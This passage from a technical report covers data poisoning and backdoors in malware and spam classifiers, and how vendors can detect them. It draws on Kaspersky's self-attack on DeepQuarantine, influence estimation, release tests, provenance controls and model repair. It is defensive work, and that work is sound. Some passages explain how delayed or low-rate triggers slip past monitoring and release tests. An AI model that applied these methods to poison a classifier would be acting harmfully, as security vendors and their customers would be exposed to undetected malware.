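| Find wrong labels after reversing 40% of them | BoostIn and LeafInfSP did about as well as checking the samples with the highest loss |

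BoostIn was about 10,000 times faster than LeafInfluence, which took longer to set up than retraining the model once for every sample. This makes BoostIn more practical for a vendor with a large training set. Checking high-loss samples found wrong labels about as well, but it would probably miss clean-label poison, because a successfully backdoored model classifies the planted files correctly.

The retraining method was poor at choosing groups of samples. It found the single most influential sample, but removing its two top-ranked samples had less effect on average than removing only the first. Brophy and colleagues found that removing even one sample could change the trees, which made the ranking of the remaining samples unreliable. Methods that treated the trees as fixed chose better groups, partly because they favoured samples similar to the target.

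None of these tests used malware or a backdoor. Most of Brophy and colleagues' tests on single predictions looked for samples that had helped the prediction, whereas a vendor investigating a missed file would look for samples that had harmed it. Attackers could use the same methods. Brophy and colleagues note that BoostIn might be useful for poisoning, and when they gave random labels to the samples it ranked highest, the models deteriorated more than with any other ranking.

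### The old model and the retrained model

Leaf similarity can miss a trigger that the model's trees don't test for. Before retraining, isolating version 38 doesn't improve a tree's predictions, so adding the trigger to two unrelated programs may not change any of their leaves. In that case, leaf similarity computed with the vendor's current model doesn't connect the planted files.

The retrained model may have learned to test for the trigger, but by then it may also contain the backdoor. The planted files may not look very similar to the retrained model either. Suppose two unrelated programs with the trigger share leaves in 150 of 500 trees, a similarity of 0.30. After retraining, each of 20 trees puts all files with the trigger in a single leaf. If the two programs already shared leaves in six of those trees and nothing else changes, their similarity rises only to 0.33. The vendor would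 have to examine individual leaves to notice the trigger.

Tree-path similarity can miss a false label if it uses a model trained on that label. The old model would place malware labeled benign among other malware, which contradicts the label. The model trained on the label may have created a benign leaf for the file and its copies, which removes the contradiction. Influence estimation has the opposite limitation, since it can't trace a mistake in the old model to files that weren't in its training data.

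A vendor can learn more by using both models before releasing the new one:

1. It trains the new model on the incoming files but keeps it out of use.
2. It looks for leaves in the new model that contain an unusually large share of new files.
3. It passes those files through the old model and calculates their similarity to one another.
4. It sends the group to an analyst if the files share a leaf in several new trees but had little in common before.

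The vendor must run the same files through both models, because leaf 12 in one model is unrelated to leaf 12 in the other. In the version 38 example, 96% of the files in the trigger's leaf are new (100 of 104), which stands out if new files make up 10% of the whole training set. A new version of a popular program might also fill a leaf with new files, but those files would probably have been similar in the old model too.

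A compiler update is still hard to tell apart from an attack. Combined triggers are also harder to find than rare ones, because new files may make up only a small share of the leaf, and the old model may already group them.

Retraining also changes many leaves for ordinary reasons. To estimate how many groups the comparison flags when there is no poisoning, the vendor could train two models on earlier data known to be clean, one with a normal monthly batch and one without, and count the flagged groups. The vendor should also keep a much older model, or one trained only on vetted files, for comparison, because if an attacker has been adding poison gradually, last month's model may already test for the trigger, and the planted files would look similar in that model and the new one.

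## Release tests and the order of controls in a retraining workflow

Vendors usually measure a retrained model's performance on a test set before releasing it, but a poisoned model can easily pass this test. Kaspersky's researchers found this when they attacked DeepQuarantine, one of the company's spam models (Securelist, *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*).

### Kaspersky's attack on DeepQuarantine

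DeepQuarantine is a neural network that holds back suspicious emails for a while. During the delay, Kaspersky's analysts and automated systems may write new spam rules. The filter then scans the message again and delivers it if no rule matches. The model examines only the message ID, the name of the sender's mail program and the order of the technical headers, because spammers leave traces there.

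The labels come from the rest of the spam filter. If the filter blocks a message because of its text, the message's headers enter the training data as spam. An outsider can therefore get another company's headers wrongly labeled as spam by sending obvious spam that imitates them. In Kaspersky's scenario, the attacker wants a rival company's real emails to be quarantined.

The researchers simulated this by adding imitation headers, labelled as spam, to the training data. They put the same proportion into the test data, since both come from the same stream of messages. The three versions of the attack differed in the message ID:

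| Version | Message ID in the poisoned headers | Poison rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model skewing | The company's domain with random characters | More than 5% |
| Timestamp backdoor | A timestamp for the day of the model's release | 0.1% |
| Delayed backdoor | A timestamp for a year later | Unknown, since it had no visible effect at release |

Securelist lists the tested rates as 0.1%, 1.5% and 10% but discusses results at 1% and 5%, so the list probably contains a misprint. In a training set of 100 million emails, the first version of the attack would require more than 5 million poisoned messages, which the researchers think Kaspersky's monitoring would probably notice. The second would require about 100,000. With 1% poison, the model relied mostly on the timestamp and quarantined more mail from other companies whose message IDs begin with a timestamp. An attacker who plants too much poison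 may therefore reveal the attack.

Precision (the share of quarantined messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the model catches) hardly changed in any version. Poisoned test data help explain this. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 real spam messages and 10,000 imitation headers labelled as spam. A clean model that catches 99,000 of the real messages and none of the imitations has a recall of 90%. A poisoned model that also catches all the imitations has a recall of 99%, so the vendor would prefer it.

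Removing the poisoned messages from the test data would not solve the problem. Suppose the test set includes a million legitimate messages, 100 of them from the target company, and the clean model wrongly quarantines 1,000 messages from other senders. If the poisoned model also quarantines all 100 of the target company's messages, precision falls only from 99.0% to 98.9%.

#### The Wasserstein test

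The next check compared the scores that the old and new models gave to messages. Standard statistical tests were little help because large samples produced significant differences even between two clean models, and small samples often contained none of the target's mail.

They had more success with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to move to match another. For scores between 0 and 1, it is

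W = ∫₀¹ |F_old(s) − F_new(s)| ds,

where F(s) is the share of messages that score *s* or less. If both sets contain the same number of scores, this equals the average gap after sorting each set. Here the new model has raised the score of one legitimate message from 0.07 to 0.92:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| New model | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
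| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The distance is 0.85/5, or 0.17. Unlike the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, it depends on how far scores move as well as how many move.

The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of predictions from models trained on clean data from different periods to learn how large a distance between models is normal. They then tested whether the distance between the original model and each poisoned model was unusually large. The test found significant differences for the first two versions of the attack and none between clean models, but it did not detect the delayed backdoor.

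Securelist doesn't report a false alarm rate or the share of test messages that came from the target company, and the result depends heavily on that share. If the scores of 100 messages in a million rise by 0.85, the distance is 0.000085. If clean versions typically differ by 0.001, the target would need to send about 0.12% of the mail to match that. A vendor could calculate the distance separately for each large sender so that other companies' mail doesn't hide the change.

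The delayed backdoor does nothing until its date arrives, so the researchers conclude that even a trial release may not reveal it. They recommend auditing the data for possible triggers. In this case, a rule against timestamps a year in the future might be enough, because legitimate mail has little reason to carry one. The rule would not help if the attacker used a pattern other than a date.

### What to test before release

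A protected test set contains files whose labels the vendor's staff have checked, and it is stored where submissions can't reach it. Securelist recommends one but questions how long it would stay current. The vendor would need to add vetted new files and keep the old ones, because a gradual attack may be visible only over a longer period.

Even on clean test data, average scores are a poor way to detect an attack with a narrow target. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes Bi-Iocane, an attack that can make a detector miss chosen malware or raise false alarms on chosen harmless files. In tests on several detectors trained on poisoned data, with labels from either Microsoft Defender or a set of 13 antivirus products, the attack had little effect on F1 scores for clean test files across five poison rates.

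Listing the files on which the old and new models disagree is more useful than comparing their overall accuracy. Suppose each model makes 2,000 mistakes on 200,000 test files, so both are 99% accurate. They may share 1,500 mistakes, while the new model has corrected 500 old ones and made 500 others. If 40 of the new mistakes are false alarms on versions of the same program, the vendor has good reason to delay the release.

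A vendor can also test suspected triggers. It could take feature values shared by many new benign files, copy them into the feature lists of 1,000 vetted malicious files, and run the old and new models on the altered lists. If the old model detects 950 and the new model only 400, training on the new files has probably led the new model to associate those values with benign files. The old model is a control because some values, such as those of a valid signature, may make malware look harmless to both models. The vendor can run this test without building working programs, but has to guess which values to copy.

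For neural networks, *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (2026) proposes comparing a model's internal behaviour before and after an update. The defender starts with a model trained on fully trusted data, updates it with new data, and checks whether the internal changes are consistent with a normal update. The check requires a small clean subset of the new data, which the defender uses only for testing. A vendor that has accepted outside files for years may not have a fully trusted model.

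### The order of the controls

These tests come late in a sequence of checks. The order below is inferred from what each step needs from earlier steps, and the detection rate of the whole sequence is unknown.

| Step | Attack it addresses | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record provenance | Changes to stored data | Files that were poisoned before they arrived |
| 2. Hold new samples | Malware that engines miss at first; uploads timed just before training | Malware that engines never detect; patient attackers |
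| 3. Limit each source | Large numbers of files or reports from a few accounts | Many accounts, or a botnet |
| 4. Group near-duplicates | Thousands of variants of one file | The same trigger in unrelated programs |
| 5. Recheck labels | Label poisoning | Clean-label poisoning |
| 6. Score outliers | Triggers with rare values; harmless files made to resemble malware | Triggers with common values in ordinary files |
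| 7. Review | Groups of files that share unexplained values | Planted files that no earlier step flagged |
| 8. Retrain without releasing | Backdoors visible only in the new model's leaves or scores | Triggers that closely resemble normal features |
| 9. Compare on a protected test set | Mistakes on known programs or malware families | Triggers that no test file contains |
| 10. Release in stages | False alarms on programs missing from the test set | Delayed triggers; malware the attacker hasn't used yet |
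| 11. Keep earlier versions | Any attack discovered after release | Gradual poisoning that also affected the earlier versions |

#### Before training

The vendor should record provenance first, because it can't limit sources later without knowing where files came from. For each file, it should store a cryptographic hash, the source and arrival time, every label with its date, and the models trained on the file. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends a signed database that only allows additions. Anyone who revises data should sign the change. Before each training run, the vendor should check the database's certificate, and stop the run and audit the data if the check fails.

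Signing each file when it arrives would stop an intruder from quietly editing stored records, as in the botnet experiment by Apruzzese and colleagues. It wouldn't help with a poisoned file uploaded by a stranger, because the signature only proves that the file hasn't changed since it arrived.

Holding files gives antivirus verdicts time to settle and makes attacks harder to time. The NSA guidance discusses the timing problem for Wikipedia. Snapshots of the site are taken on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit pages shortly before one and get the edits into the dataset before anyone corrects them. The guidance cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It recommends randomising the order in which pages are copied, or freezing edits long enough for review. A security vendor could similarly vary how long it holds files. New malware needs to enter the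 training set quickly, so the vendor could keep the full delay for files labelled benign and admit malware earlier once its staff have confirmed the label.

Near-copies should be grouped before outlier scoring because thousands of them can form a dense region that an outlier filter can miss. Capping each group then stops them from counting as thousands of separate examples. Rechecking labels after grouping lets the vendor compare the labels within each group. Chistyakov and Andreev report that Kaspersky checks all labelled files from outside feeds against its own databases and combines several models with analysts' judgement. Its behavioural models can also reject a file's classification when the file is too unusual for the result to be trusted.

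Analysts should decide separately whether a file's label is correct and whether the file belongs in the training set, because a harmless file that contains a backdoor trigger passes a review that checks only labels.

#### Training, release and rollback

The choice of model can also limit what an attacker gains. Chistyakov and Andreev describe behavioural models in which extra lines in a program's activity log can only raise the probability that it is malicious. Malware authors can't evade such a model by adding harmless-looking actions. A trigger made of added actions shouldn't work either, since the model can't learn that an extra action makes a program safer. An attacker could still try to teach the model that certain malicious actions matter less, or use a trigger that removes actions.

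A staged release, which starts with a small group of customers, is best at revealing false alarms, but it can miss false alarms on programs with few users. Suppose a vendor with a million customers starts with 10,000 of them. A program installed on one machine in 5,000 would be on about two machines in this group, and there is a 14% chance that it would be on none. A backdoor that hides malware is harder to notice, because the attacker can wait until the release is complete before using it.

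If something goes wrong, the vendor can return to an earlier version while it looks for the cause. This may reduce performance only slightly over a few weeks, since Joyce and colleagues found only a small loss in the first 12 weeks after training. The main risk is malware families that appeared after the earlier version was trained, though the vendor can cover some of them with hand-written rules. If the most recent versions are also poisoned, the vendor can use one of the older models it kept for comparing leaves. It also needs the matching feature-extraction code and alarm thresholds, because an old model may behave differently without them.

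### The review load

Even an accurate filter sends analysts mostly clean files if poison is rare. Suppose 1,000 files in a batch of 1,000,000 are poisoned. A filter catches 95.6% of them, the figure that Dolejš and colleagues reported for their most heavily altered files, and is assumed to wrongly flag 2% of the rest:

- poisoned files flagged: 1,000 × 0.956 = 956
- clean files flagged: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980
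- total for review: 20,936

Only 4.6% of the flagged files are poisoned, and the filter misses another 44 poisoned files. At 80 files a day, one analyst would need 262 working days to review all the flagged files. For half of the flagged files to be poisoned, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean file in 1,000.

The assumed 2% is also low for that filter, which rejected 15.5% of clean data in its own evaluation. The next table shows the effect of the higher rate. The last row returns to 2% and adds a second check, which is assumed to confirm 90% of the poisoned files flagged by the first check and 5% of the clean ones.

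| Filter | Files to review | Share poisoned | Analyst days | Poisoned files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flags 2% | 20,936 | 4.6% | 262 | 44 |
| Wrongly flags 15.5% | 155,801 | 0.6% | 1,948 | 44 |
| Wrongly flags 2%, with a second check | 1,859 | 46% | 23 | 140 |

The second check makes the review manageable, but more than three times as many poisoned files get through. To reduce this problem, the vendor could exclude any file that either check flagged when it runs the current training, and review only the files that both flagged. It would lose about 2% of its clean data for that round. Much of this might be rare legitimate software, so analysts should also review excluded programs that many customers use.

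Analysts would save more time by examining one file from each group of similar files. If the 20,936 files fell into groups of ten, the analysts could finish in 26 days. Like group caps, this works poorly for a trigger spread across unrelated programs.

The 44 missed files are 0.0044% of the batch, far below the rates used in most backdoor experiments. They could still be enough to make the classifier wrongly clear or flag one particular program, since five copies were sometimes enough in the TikTok simulation. They may also be more dangerous than the average planted file, because an attacker who tests files against a similar filter will submit those that pass.

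### Advice from security and standards agencies

The NSA guidance covers AI systems in general and is mainly for organisations that use them. Beyond provenance, it recommends repeating verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and cleaning the data before every training run. It suggests detecting anomalies, removing near-duplicates and combining several models, but gives no thresholds or detection rates. It also advises organisations that use outside datasets or models to consider requiring suppliers to certify that these contain no known compromised data.

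Two of its recommendations need qualification for security classifiers. The first is to treat slow changes in a model's performance or data as more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones as more likely to be an attack. The speed of a change may help a vendor decide what to investigate first, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The Boiling Frog attack was gradual, and the delayed backdoor in DeepQuarantine caused no visible change, while a compiler update can change thousands of harmless programs within days.

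The second is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poison, which the guidance says works only if there are few poisoned samples. This can take a lot of data when the trigger is rare. In the earlier example with version 38, the training set had 10,000 clean files, four of them with that version, and the attacker added 100 harmless ones. With 100,000 clean files, 40 would have version 38, half of them malicious. The leaf's value would be

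(20 × 0.5 − 120 × 0.5) / (140 × 0.25) = −1.43,

compared with −1.92 before. The malware in that example would then have a 0.52 probability of being malicious instead of 0.40. Ten times as much clean data would thus bring it only just above the detection threshold.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology says that ordinary measures such as precision and recall usually reveal poisoning that degrades the whole model, but that attacks on particular samples are notoriously difficult to defend against. For those attacks, it suggests access controls, data cleaning and records of where data came from. It also mentions differential privacy, which limits how much any one training sample can affect the model, but warns that this may reduce accuracy.

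For backdoors, NIST discusses several kinds of defence and their limits:

- Data cleaning works best when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of the data and is weaker against stealthy attacks.
- Methods that reconstruct the trigger generally assume a fixed pattern, so triggers that vary between files could defeat them.
- Methods that inspect the finished model, such as MNTD, can be expensive.
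- Certified defences, such as Deep Partition Aggregation, can guarantee a result only for a limited amount of poison.

Most of these methods were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers, and NIST calls for further research. It also cites a result directly relevant to security classifiers, which is that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data without assumptions about the attack. Combined triggers are a good example of such a backdoor.

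### Repairing a model after training

A vendor that finds a backdoor in its model can delete the planted files and retrain, but a company that bought the model may not have the training data or know which files to delete. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) proposes repairing the model itself with a small set of clean, labelled files. The method is for neural networks with batch normalisation layers, which store the average and variance of the values that passed through them during training. If the training data included planted files, the stored figures reflect those files too.

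The repair has three steps:

1. The defender trains a new network on the clean files, minimising (classification error) + α × (difference from the poisoned network's stored figures). The second term makes the new network imitate the poisoned one.
2. The defender marks the neurons that this training most strongly tries to change, since they probably contribute to the backdoor.
3. The defender adds random noise to the poisoned network and continues training it on the clean files. In every second round, an extra update moves the marked neurons in the opposite direction from normal training. Doing this in every round would damage the detection of ordinary files.

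The table shows the results when the clean files equalled 10% of the training data. The ranges cover poison rates from 0.5% to 5%, and success means that malware with the trigger passed as benign.

| Attack and dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined trigger, EMBER | 98.8–99.4% | 15.4–17.8% | 98.9–99.0% | 96.4–96.6% |
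| Jigsaw Puzzle, AndroZoo | 82.9–99.9% | 0.9–13.3% | 98.5–98.6% | 96.6–96.9% |

Ordinary training on the same clean files left the EMBER attack's success rate above 99%, so the method's improvement is large. But the paper's claim that the method reduces attack success from 100% to almost 0% holds only for some of the Android tests. With clean files equal to 1% of the training data (983 apps), attack success on AndroZoo fell to between 0.7% and 4%, while accuracy dropped to between 91% and 96%.

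Nguyen and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to false alarms. Half of EMBER's test files are benign, so a drop of 2.4 points would mean false alarms on another 5% or so of those files. That would make the repaired model unusable as a commercial antivirus product without further work. Another 20 rounds of training on the clean Android apps restored 0.7 to 1.4 points of accuracy, and the trigger then worked on at most about 8% of malware.

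The EMBER results suggest that the repair made the network more likely to flag files in general, rather than returning it to its clean state. The repaired network let through only 15% to 18% of the malware with the trigger, while a clean network let through 70% because the trigger used values that look benign. The repair method also assumes that all the files it uses are clean. It doesn't apply to boosted trees, which have no neurons, so vendors that use them need the earlier versions and provenance records to rebuild them.

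### Checking inputs for a learned trigger

A vendor that can't repair or replace a poisoned model immediately could try to detect the trigger in incoming files. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues developed such a check in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. They assume the model already contains a backdoor and the incoming data include triggered samples and ordinary drift.

The check replaces some of a sample's most important features with values from a random sample of another class, repeats this many times, and averages the model's raw scores. It then calculates

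change = |(average score after replacement − original score) / original score| × 100%.

If the replacements break the trigger, malware that looked benign should now look malicious. For example, a rise in score from −4 to 5 is a 225% change, while a rise from −4 to −2 is a 50% change.

Yudin and colleagues first tested this on network traffic, with triggers in 5% of the benign training samples. In one test, they treated Gmail as a new application by leaving it out of the training data. After replacing 100 features, they measured these average changes:

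| Traffic | Change in score |
|---|---|
| With the trigger | About 225% |
| New application (Gmail) | About 150% |
| Familiar applications and malware | 25–75% |

Across the researchers' network models, a threshold of 140% to 160% best balanced detecting triggers against avoiding false alarms. The average for Gmail traffic, which was new to the model, was close to this threshold, so the check would probably mistake much of it for poison. When the researchers left out Tinba, a type of botnet malware, instead of Gmail, the triggered samples still stood out, but the new malware looked like familiar traffic. The researchers kept only models on which the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, and weaker backdoors may produce smaller changes.

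An earlier check, DUBIOUS, caught 96% of the triggered samples but was wrong on 32% of all samples, mostly because it rejected benign traffic. Its error rate rose to 72% on the new Gmail traffic. On Android apps, the new check again found the largest changes in triggered samples and the next largest in new malware families. CADE's distances did not separate these two groups well. The researchers call their results preliminary.

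The percentage formula can also exaggerate small changes. A borderline sample with no trigger changes by 225% too if its score moves from −0.2 to 0.25, so a vendor should look at the absolute change as well. Computing time may be another obstacle. The Android tests used 10,000 altered versions of each app at every noise level, which would mean a billion predictions per level for a batch of 100,000 apps.

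The check can't stop the first planted files from entering the training data, because the current model hasn't yet learned their trigger and replacing the trigger has no special effect. It could help keep later files with the same trigger out of the next training run, or help detect malware that uses the trigger after the model is released.
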